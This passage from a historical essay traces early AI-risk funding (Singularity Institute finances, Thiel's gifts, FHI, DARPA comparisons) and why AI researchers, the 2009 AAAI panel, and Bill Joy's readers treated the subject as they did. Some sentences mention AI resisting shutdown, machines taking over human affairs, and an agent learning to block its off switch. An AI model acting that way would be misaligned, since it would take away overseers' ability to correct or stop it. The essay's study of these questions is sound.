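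In November 2002 the Atkinses told supporters that they had run into financial trouble and could no longer give money, though they would stay on the board. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that another donor had given enough to continue his fellowship for four months. After that he would live on his savings, and when those ran low he would look for a job that left him enough energy to do some work on the Singularity, an outcome he said he would consider a failure. He estimated that it would take $32,000 a year to replace his stipend and free housing and keep him working full-time on Friendly AI.

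He hoped for an individual donor or a small foundation whose founder could decide quickly, because he thought large foundations were unlikely to fund anything so unusual. Because he was a director of the institute as well as a research fellow, it would pay him only from donations earmarked for the fellowship.

Eighteen months later the institute was still trying to fund this one salary. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) sought major donors to match up to $10,000 in smaller gifts, to give Yudkowsky what the bulletin called a "subsistence salary". One supporter had pledged the first $2,000.

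The same bulletin lists nine donors for March and April 2004, one of them anonymous. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, another donor gave $1,200, and two gave $200 each. The other five had signed up for monthly gifts of $10 to $150, totaling $280 a month. If all five paid in both months, the institute took in $9,160, and Evans provided 76% of it. The monthly gifts, its only predictable income from this group, came to $3,360 a year, about a seventh of the old fellowship.

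### The tax returns

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990 or the shorter Form 990-EZ, with the Internal Revenue Service. *SIAI* (2011), by an outside contributor to the blog LessWrong, goes through the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009. The contributor had never given the institute money, but by the end he had decided that he should. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of charities, adds figures for 2010.

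The table combines the two, and its 2009 receipts come from an email by the institute's chief operating officer. A dash means that the table lacks a figure, not that the institute failed to file.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Result | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2003 | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2004 | — | — | Surplus | $32,450 |
| 2005 | — | — | Surplus | $95,105 |
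| 2006 | — | — | Surplus | — |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | At least $101,577 | Surplus | — |
| 2008 | — | — | Deficit | — |
| 2009 | $631,794 (gross receipts) | — | Surplus before a theft | About $169,600 |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | Surplus of $270,229 | $439,831 |

The minimum revenue for 2007 is the sum of three large gifts, and the minimum spending is the cost of that year's Singularity Summit. The 2009 revenue figure is gross receipts, which are counted before costs are subtracted, so actual revenue may have been a little lower. The 2009 assets figure is net assets at the end of 2010 minus the 2010 surplus.

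The returns contain mistakes. The 2005 return implied that the institute ended the year with $165,284, but the 2006 return started from $95,105. According to *SIAI*, the 2005 form probably omitted about $70,000 of programme spending from its balance sheet, and no money was missing. With that corrected, the institute took in about $62,700 more than it spent in 2005.

*SIAI* has no data for 2000 and 2001, when the Atkinses were the main supporters, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists a tax return for every year from 2000. Even a complete set of returns would understate the resources that went into the early work, because free housing may not be recorded as income and volunteers' time certainly isn't.

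### Thiel and the other large donors

The institute's finances changed when it found Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had co-founded the payments company PayPal. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Less than two years earlier, the institute had been looking for someone to match $10,000. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes Thiel's challenge as successful, so it should have raised about $200,000.

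In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These gifts total $323,000, enough to pay for ten researchers on the terms Yudkowsky had asked for in 2002. *SIAI* describes them as most of the institute's donations that year. It also reports that a few rich people provided most of the money, contrary to an initial expectation of many small donors.

Thiel was still the largest donor in 2010. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed members of the institute's staff, who said they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. By that account he provided between 36% and 50% of the money. The staff were giving rough figures, however, and the tax return for 2010 is higher. If the whole $250,000 arrived in that calendar year, his share works out as follows:

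- $250,000 ÷ $756,002 in donations = 33%
- $250,000 ÷ $914,898 in total revenue = 27%

Without his donations, the institute's revenue in 2010 would have been $664,898, just enough to cover its spending of $644,669. By this measure it was much less fragile than in 2002, when losing one couple's support put its only research post in danger. But its reserves at the end of 2010 would have lasted only about eight months at that year's rate of spending, and it couldn't safely promise anyone a long career while it depended on one man for a third of its donations.

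There were still few small donors. In 2011 Louie Helm, who helped with the institute's fundraising, complained in a comment under *SIAI* that its page on Causes, a donation service on Facebook, was stuck at $9,606.01. That ranked the institute about 350th on the site, behind a charity called Romania Animal Rescue. Helm pointed out that the page was only one way to give, but its total shows how little the cause appealed to people outside the institute's circle.

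The other source of income was the Singularity Summit. *SIAI* is wrong to say that the conference was free until 2008, since Emerson (2007) offered $50 tickets in his invitation to that year's event, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. He explained that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience. The 2007 summit cost $101,577, so more than 2,000 people would have had to pay full price for tickets alone to cover it. Higher fees and sponsors gradually closed the gap. In 2010 the institute earned $158,891 from its programmes, 17% of its revenue, and the summit made a profit for the first time.

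The summit was therefore a large part of the budget, but by 2010 it no longer lost money. Its income also makes the institute look richer than it was, because an organisation that takes in $150,000 for a conference and spends nearly all of it on the conference gains little for research.

### What the money bought

Until 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. From 2006 it paid its officers salaries, and their combined pay jumped the year the large donations began. Their pay then fell for several years while donations kept rising, because more of the money went to the summit and the visiting fellows.

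The 2009 return gives Yudkowsky's pay as $95,000, which drew some attention from LessWrong readers. He replied that the payroll company had mistakenly counted his first month's salary for 2010 in 2009. By early 2011 he was earning about $80,000, according to Karnofsky's notes. Michael Vassar earned $60,000, Amy Willey Labenz, the chief operating officer, about $50,000, and Anna Salamon $36,000. *SIAI* judged that Yudkowsky could have earned much more as a programmer at a private company.

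Those four salaries came to $226,000 a year. The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year. Everyone in it received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month. Together, the salaries and the programme made up $406,000 of the roughly $500,000 that the staff said the institute spent each year. The 2010 tax return lists spending of $644,669. The staff may have left out the summit because it paid for itself, which would explain most of the difference.

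It is harder to say how much of this paid for AI safety research, but only a minority of the budget went directly to the technical problem. When Karnofsky spoke to the institute, Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into two books, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to interpret the scientific literature on subjects such as nutrition. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications, and two researchers on $1,500 a month, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, were preparing work for an AGI conference. The fellows were trying to model Friendliness and also thinking about why humans have not met any extraterrestrials. Staff defended the books and the fellowships as ways of recruiting people who might later build a Friendly AI.

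The institute's 2009 return reports a loss of $118,803 from the theft that Willey Labenz had uncovered, equal to 19% of the year's gross receipts. Without the theft, the institute would have finished the year with about $288,000, so it lost around two-fifths of its reserves, or a little over two months of spending at the 2010 rate.

The institute pressed criminal charges and was trying to recover the money. According to a comment under *SIAI* by a reader who knew its affairs, board members could now view its bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had also changed, and now consisted of Yudkowsky, Vassar and three major recent donors. The donors had good reason to watch the spending, but the arrangement left the institute with few people in charge who were neither donors nor paid by it. Another reader thought it embarrassing that an organisation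 devoted to protecting humanity had fallen victim to such an ordinary risk.

### Oxford's share

FHI had a richer patron in James Martin, who gave Oxford more than £70 million. Most of that money went elsewhere, because the gift paid for a whole school of institutes that worked on the problems of the 21st century. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the school funded FHI directly from 2005 to 2012. The first grant was for three years, so the school must have extended its support at least once.

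The size of that first grant is uncertain, but the number of staff allows a rough estimate. Assuming each of the four salaried posts cost the university between £60,000 and £100,000 a year including overheads, three years would have cost between £720,000 and £1.2 million, at most 2% of Martin's gift. The grant may have been smaller, since the ENHANCE project also supported work at FHI.

The conditions attached to the money mattered as much as the amount. FHI had too little private money to give up academic grants, which steered it towards more conventional work. Sandberg quotes someone writing on FHI's behalf who feared that private donors might see this less important research and decide not to give. The Singularity Institute's donors, by contrast, left it free to work on AI, but if they stopped giving, it had no university to pay its staff.

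FHI had no separate budget for AI before 2011, so any figure for its spending on the subject is a guess. If its staff together did one full-time researcher's work on AI in 2009, which is a generous estimate, that work cost between £60,000 and £100,000, or roughly $95,000 to $155,000 at 2009 exchange rates.

### Public money for machine ethics

Governments funded some research on ethical machines. The US Army funded Arkin's ethical governor, and the National Science Foundation supported Michael Anderson's work on programs such as MedEthEx. The European Union paid for ETHICBOTS, a project that began in 2005 and brought philosophers and engineers together to discuss the ethics of robots and of devices connected to the human body.

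No reliable total exists for these grants. The money went to separate universities under programmes with different purposes, and a grant for "robot ethics" might pay for software, philosophy or a series of meetings. Spending on the early work on safe agents is even harder to estimate. Pynadath and Tambe's work on Friday, for example, was part of a larger project on teams of agents, and the budget did not list the safety work separately.

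The list does show that public funders were willing to pay for research on potentially harmful machines, provided an agency expected to use or regulate machines of that kind. None of the three projects was about superintelligence.

### Compared with a large AI programme

In 2003 DARPA started Personalized Assistant that Learns, a programme to build an office assistant that could organise a user's information, schedule meetings and learn from experience. Its largest project, at the research institute SRI International, later led to Apple's Siri. Press accounts usually put the cost at around $150 million over five years, a round figure but good enough for comparing scale.

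For the other side of the comparison, it makes sense to take the highest plausible estimate of what the AI risk groups spent in 2009. This counts every dollar the Singularity Institute received, including money for the summit, and the upper guess for FHI:

- DARPA's programme: $150 million ÷ 5 = $30 million a year
- AI risk: $631,794 + $155,000 = about $787,000
- Ratio: $30 million ÷ $787,000 = about 38

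One programme for one kind of assistant therefore cost about 38 times as much each year as all the organised work on catastrophic risk from AI. The ratio for technical research alone would be much higher, because most of the AI risk groups' $787,000 went on other things. The gap would also be far larger in a comparison with all AI research, including the work of companies.

The Singularity Institute's budget was also small compared with that of even one AI project in the 1960s, when the field was much smaller. The MIT project that DARPA funded spent about $767,000 a year on AI, more than the institute spent in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation. Prices rose about sevenfold in between, so the project's AI work cost over $5 million a year in 2010 dollars, or eight times the institute's whole budget.

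These ratios exaggerate the disadvantage in one respect. DARPA's contractors had to build and test large software systems, whereas the people who wrote about superintelligence mainly needed time to think. Another $30 million would have been difficult to spend on them in 2009, when hardly anyone was qualified for the work and nobody had agreed on what it should involve.

The institute's staff did not claim to need nearly that much. When Karnofsky asked whether more funding would let them do substantially more, they said they had no immediate plans for it. They did mention better living and working space, and Vassar's panel of experts, which might not belong to the institute. They said a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but they first had to work out the theory and find the right team.

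## Why did most AI researchers set the subject aside?

AI researchers were the people best qualified to work out a theory of safe AI, but nearly all of them worked on something else. Their surveys, reports and recollections point to five reasons. They thought human-level AI was a long way off, and talk of it reminded them of promises the field had failed to keep. They built careers on narrow results that colleagues could measure. They had no system on which to test ideas about safety, and most of the warnings came from people outside the field, whom they distrusted. There is good evidence that human-level AI seemed remote to them and that they distrusted outsiders, but less evidence about the role of careers.

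### How far away did AGI seem?

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 for the fiftieth anniversary of its summer project on AI. Five veterans of that project attended, along with other prominent researchers and several dozen DARPA-sponsored students. The organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions and collected the answers with wireless voting devices. Müller and Bostrom (2016) first published some of the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

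One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Another was when people would understand how the brain is organised well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought.

| Earliest date | Simulate every aspect of intelligence (123 votes) | Understand the brain's organisation well enough (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
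| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

On the first question, 100 of the 123 voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never". But AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) repeats Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought "every aspect" included consciousness. Someone who read it that way and believed no machine could be conscious would vote "never" even if he expected machines to design better machines, which is all that Good's intelligence explosion requires. On the second question, only 14% said "never", and almost half expected the necessary understanding within 50 years.

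The veterans disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. John McCarthy thought it was likely by 2056, though not certain. Oliver Selfridge thought machines would still fall short in 2056, while Ray Solomonoff believed that really smart machines were not far off.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 survey of a very different group, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers who hoped to build AGI. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students and four faculty members. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

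The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third grader, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass humans. For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. When asked to assume that AGI research received $100 billion a year (a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms), respondents changed their dates by only a few years, because many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

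Goertzel and his colleagues also asked how likely it was that the first AI to pass the Turing test would turn out badly for humanity if it came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Some respondents worried mainly about the AI, and others about the people who would control it.

Respondents at AGI-09 were more optimistic than those at AI@50. The typical AGI-09 respondent thought a machine had an even chance of passing the Turing test within 31 years, while only 23 of the 123 voters at AI@50 expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within 50. These figures don't support the conclusion by Goertzel and colleagues that their AGI-09 results broadly agreed with the AI@50 poll. They also concluded that nobody could still call imminent human-level AI a fringe belief. The two polls used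 different milestones and sampled different groups. AGI-09 attracted researchers who had chosen to work on AGI and so didn't think it was hopeless.

Neither group was a random sample of AI researchers. If both had been, the 41% of AI@50 voters who said "never" would have carried a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and the four worried respondents at AGI-09 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 42%. Because people chose to attend these conferences, the real uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size. Surveys like these can show that some serious researchers held a view, and can reveal a gap between two groups as wide as this one, but they can't show what proportion of the field held the view. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) acknowledged in *Machine Intelligence Survey* that their own poll of 35 people at an Oxford conference "doesn't prove anything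 in particular".

A much older poll suggests that AI researchers had not always dismissed the danger. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), fewer than a third expected human-level AI by 1992, nearly another third expected it by 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Nobody knows how many people answered that question, so the result is only suggestive.

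From about 2012, Robin Hanson asked around ten AI specialists how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. About half the answers fell between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years. The sample was tiny, but he asked about something the specialists knew well, and their answers help explain why someone working on vision or language could honestly believe AGI was several generations away.

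### Old promises and careers

Thinking AGI was remote doesn't explain why researchers would avoid the words for it. When Müller and Bostrom designed a questionnaire in 2012, they left out "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because each term would have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp. They found that the idea of "human-level" intelligence also provoked resistance, and they ended up inventing the term "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

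The AI winters had made researchers wary of talking about human-level intelligence. In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that by 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most of his colleagues no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. Krueger already knew the argument that an AI might seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. If many newcomers made the same assumption, senior researchers' silence would have been enough to keep the subject off the agenda, whatever the reason for it.

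Career incentives also discouraged work on the subject. A doctoral student who reduced a speech recogniser's error rate from 20% to 18% had a result that a referee could check and an employer could use, while a student who argued that a future machine might resist its owner had no comparable result. At AI@50, Marvin Minsky complained that too many people in AI did what was popular and published only their successes. Eugene Charniak said in the same discussions that statistical methods had taken over his field, language processing, because they worked.

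These incentives also held back work on AGI itself, apart from any concern about safety. *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) describes human-level AI as one of the field's core goals since its beginning, but one that by then occupied "only a fraction of the field's efforts". The incentives were real, but their effect on safety research is hard to document because researchers rarely record the projects they decide not to start. They also didn't rule out every kind of safety work, since papers on Weld and Etzioni's planner and on MedEthEx had both appeared at good conferences.

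### Nothing to test, and the wrong messengers

The dangers that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro described would appear only in a system that could represent itself, its operators and its own future. No such system existed, so researchers could not test whether a safeguard worked. A chess program of 2005, for example, could not resist being switched off, because its model of the world contained only the board and pieces.

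Machines could barely perceive the world and could not reliably recognise a human, so it would have seemed odd to worry about their plans for humanity. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman recalls that researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input, but in practice nothing did. He says that Stanley, the car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, drove around "blind".

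Researchers could have run some experiments even without a suitable system. With the learning methods available in 2005, a programmer could have built a toy grid world in which one square was the agent's off switch, then checked whether the agent learned to block it. Researchers would have learned little about superintelligence from this, but they would have had a problem to work on and a way to compare solutions. A deeper difficulty, according to Krueger, is that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI would kill everyone. Researchers who trust experiments will tend to dismiss a danger they can't test safely.

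AI researchers also distrusted the people who raised the subject. Krueger thinks they were too quick to write off outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, and that many researchers did not know the arguments. Their distrust was partly excusable, because nobody can read every unsolicited theory about their field, and a specialist who read only work from journals and academics would have skipped nearly everything the Singularity Institute published. But credentials can't be the whole explanation, because by that standard researchers should still have read Wiener and Good, who had excellent credentials, and Omohundro, who had worked on machine learning.

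### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), formerly the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, began a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned the study and chaired it with Selman. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), he intended it mainly as a reflection within the field.

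The AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. Among them were the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden; Tom Mitchell, a leading figure in machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built Stanley; and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known advocates of deep learning. Several had worked on preventing machines from doing harm. Oren Etzioni had helped design the planner that would not delete irreplaceable files, Milind Tambe had dealt with the overeager Friday agents, and Diana Spears had published her proofs about adaptive agents under the name Diana Gordon. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI.

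The panel's terms of reference mentioned Good and Vinge by name. They asked members to consider when machines might reach or exceed human abilities, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of them. The panel split into three groups:

- David McAllester chaired the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. It reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems.
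- Milind Tambe's group was to study the nature and timing of disruptive advances. The chairs' report describes its subject as shorter-term challenges. It discussed privacy, systems that could explain their reasoning, the handover of control between people and machines, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malware.
- David Waltz chaired the group on ethical and legal questions. It considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, decisions about medical treatment and weapons, and machines that display emotions they don't have.

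After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. The chairs chose the place partly for that symbolism, but they thought the two situations were very different. In 1975 biologists had just learned to modify genetic material and had suspended some of their own experiments, whereas AI had progressed so gradually that its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

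*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published in August 2009, presents the panel's main findings. Members shared an "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group on control suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to draw attention back to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

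The interim report does not explain why the scientists felt comfortable. The closest it comes is the remark about the slow pace of progress, which concerns when a powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it. Horvitz and Selman also mention that some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different kinds. Without a clear definition, it would have been hard to judge how likely such an event was. The members may have had better arguments in their private discussions, but readers could not assess them. The report also gives no forecast of when machines might reach human-level ability, although that question was in the terms of reference.

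According to Selman's later summary, members thought that developments in AI needed careful study, but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". They felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. His summary is the most direct evidence that the source of the warnings affected how leading researchers received them.

Despite its scepticism, the panel called for some safety research into better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, so as to reduce unexpected outcomes. Gordon's work on adaptive agents was an example. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the panel also reviewed what might be seen as modern, more formal versions of Asimov's laws. He thought that progress on such methods would bear on fears about losing control of intelligent machines.

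Six members had presented the panel's work in July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists the session as one hour long. Ten days after the session, the *New York Times* ran an article headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which must have fallen short of the reassurance the group on control wanted.

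The interim report says that the final report "has not yet been issued", and it almost certainly never was. The same sentence appears in the 2012 reprint, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a book on the Singularity, and the AAAI's page about the panel still offers only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. Horvitz instead used the panel as the starting point for the One Hundred Year Study, a programme of regular reports on AI that Stanford University launched in 2014. In his plan for the study, he listed loss of control as a subject to examine and commented that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

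The 2012 reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, a computer scientist who worked on brain-inspired learning, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at not having had a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and warned that dismissing the possibility could be a historic mistake. Vinge, who was more relaxed, agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help, because more people would take part over time.

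### One textbook, three editions

Students were more likely to come across the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig. It became the field's standard textbook, so its editions show roughly what a well-informed teacher thought a newcomer should know.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) writes that the question of success occurred to him while he was reading a novel by David Lodge. A character asks a panel of quarrelling literary theorists what would happen if everybody agreed with them, and the theorists are dismayed. Russell realised that AI researchers could face a similar question. They had always wanted to create human-level or superhuman AI, but had given little or no thought to what would follow. The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, therefore ended with a section called "What If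 We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion.

The second edition, in 2003, had a separate section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. The section listed the end of the human race as a possible risk, after others such as unemployment and the loss of privacy.

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2009, also discussed the subject in its first chapter. A LessWrong post, *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, noted that the Singularity appeared on page 12 and AGI and Friendly AI on page 27. The later section on risks devoted about three and a half pages to the possible end of the human race. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), that section quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including his condition about control, and then discussed Yudkowsky's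 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Russell and Norvig described the challenge as designing checks and balances for AI systems that change over time, and giving those systems utility functions that would stay friendly as they changed.

By 2009, students at about 1,200 universities could read about Friendly AI in an assigned book, so at least some academics had probably come across the argument. This doesn't show that they took it seriously, since the passage appeared near the end of a very long book and mostly reported what others had said. A lecturer with one term to teach search, logic, probability and learning could easily leave it out.

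### Was the work premature?

A researcher in 2005 had a reasonable argument for waiting, because nobody knew what kind of system an AGI would be, and a safety method designed for the wrong kind might be useless. Selman points out that many researchers had moved away from neural networks and did not foresee their later success. If a hundred people had worked on safety in 2005, many would probably have studied systems based on logic or hand-built planners. Yudkowsky, who started early, had already declared most of his first attempts obsolete.

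Waiting would also have let researchers work on problems that were already killing people. Horvitz complained that people were dying unnecessarily because methods that could improve healthcare were not widely used, and he expected such delays to keep mattering more than the worries some people had voiced. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the panel, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. His reply has force because human-level AI was the field's own declared aim.

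Waiting for a clear warning is safe only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare. If working out how to make an AGI safe takes 20 years, and researchers agree that AGI is coming only five years before it arrives, the work has to start 15 years before they agree. Legg thought Friendliness would take longer to solve than AGI, and if Yudkowsky was right about a sudden takeoff, there might be almost no warning.

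Even the AI@50 poll gives some support for starting early. Nine of the 123 voters, or 7%, thought machines might simulate all of human intelligence within 25 years. Votes are not probabilities, but suppose a cautious researcher took 7% as the chance of AGI by 2031, and saw a one in ten chance that it would go disastrously wrong without preparation. The chance of disaster would then be 0.7%, or about one in 140. That risk would hardly justify halting AI research, but it would easily justify funding more researchers than the handful then working on the problem.

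Sceptics can object that almost any imagined catastrophe looks worth preparing for if you multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. The numbers in this case are also very uncertain. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts' predictions about AI varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. This undermines Vinge's dates and Yudkowsky's early guesses, but it undermines the belief that AGI was at least 50 years away just as much. A researcher who accepted that nobody could forecast AGI had less reason to put off safety work until AGI looked close.

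The biologists who met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA acted only once the danger was close, which seems to support waiting. But as Selman notes, they could contain their experiments with physical safeguards that dealt with much of the risk. AI researchers had no such safeguards, and somebody would have had to invent them first.

The researchers were therefore right that nobody in 2005 could have designed a safe superintelligence, as the institute that had set out to do so was discovering. But they were wrong if they concluded that there was nothing useful to do. Omohundro's argument did not depend on any particular kind of AI, so a critic with the right training could have looked for its weak points at any time. Researchers could also have defined an intelligence explosion precisely, built toy worlds with off switches, or extended Gordon's proofs to more complicated agents. In 2009 the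 AAAI panel, which included several of the people who had done the earlier work, recommended research along some of these lines but had no money to fund it.

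## Why did donors, governments and the press look elsewhere?

Funders and journalists could not judge for themselves whether AI might endanger humanity, so they relied on the judgement of people who seemed qualified to. The scepticism of AI researchers therefore deprived the subject of money as well as talent. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told the Singularity Institute's staff that he knew very little about AI research, so he had looked at how better-informed people behaved. He had found that the famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and that the best qualified of those he knew personally disagreed with them.

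In 2000 a famous computer scientist gave a prominent public warning, so a lack of warnings cannot be the whole explanation. The discussion that followed was mostly about technologies other than AI.

### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had developed Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage, which troubled Joy, described how people might come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy then discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

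In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) named three dangerous technologies: robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought an individual or a small group might need only knowledge to misuse them, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered germ or a tiny machine might also copy itself.

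His argument about AI mostly concerned hardware. He had expected the usual rate of improvement in computer speed to end around 2010, but recent work on circuits made of single molecules had persuaded him that it could continue for another 30 years. By 2030 people could then build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. From there it would be a small step to robots that made improved copies of themselves. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on what might happen next. Moravec expected robot industries in a free market to bid up the price of energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

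Joy was more credible on hardware than on intelligence. He admitted that in his own work he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and he did not explain how faster computers would produce one. He also said almost nothing about what goals such a machine would have, which was the central problem for Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Joy considered three responses. Humanity could escape into space, but would probably take its problems along. It could build shields, such as the artificial immune system that Eric Drexler had proposed against runaway nanotechnology, but such a shield might itself attack living things. He therefore recommended the third response, relinquishment, which meant giving up research that was too dangerous. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He wanted inspections to verify that everyone had stopped, and an ethical code for scientists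 like the Hippocratic oath.

A government that agreed with Joy would have tried to negotiate a treaty, and a foundation might have paid for conferences, but neither would have had much reason to fund research on making AI safe. The Singularity Institute could hardly cite the essay in support of its work, since its founders set it up four months after the essay appeared to build the kind of machine that Joy wanted people not to build.

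The essay did find readers. The Register (2000), a technology news site, called it a landmark and complained that sensationalists had seized on the Unabomber quotation. Joy had already given a short version to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published it as Joy (2000) in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. According to Manifest Technology, he then gave talks or wrote follow-up articles at least once a week. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* announced a free public lecture by him and mentioned that people had compared the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. A computing course at the University of Washington gave its students extracts.

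Joy had met with some indifference even before he published. He wrote in the essay that people who knew about the dangers told him his worries were nothing new, and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things all day. After it came out, two critics, John Seely Brown of Xerox and the researcher Paul Duguid, objected that he had projected each technology forward in a straight line and left out the governments, companies and protesters who would change its course. They had a good recent example in the opposition to genetically modified crops. Their objection is weaker for a technology that might develop too fast for anyone to respond, but Joy had given little reason to think that AI would.

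### Nanotechnology and bioterrorism

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, shortly before Joy's essay came out, so officials who wanted to show that they took such fears seriously already had a programme and a budget for one of his three technologies. In September 2000 the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the social implications of nanotechnology, and printed Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy in the proceedings. Nanotechnology also had its own vivid disaster scenario, "grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. Michael Crichton used a similar idea in his 2002 novel *Prey*.

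In December 2003 President Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. The law required the programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". This made superhuman AI a legitimate subject for federal research while the Singularity Institute was still struggling to pay one salary. But the law mentioned the subject only briefly, and the money went to people who studied nanotechnology.

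In 2005 the National Science Foundation chose Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to run centres for the study of nanotechnology in society. Their first awards were about $6.2 million and $5 million, respectively, over five years. The table compares these awards with the whole nanotechnology programme and with the high estimate of what the AI risk groups spent in 2009.

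| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
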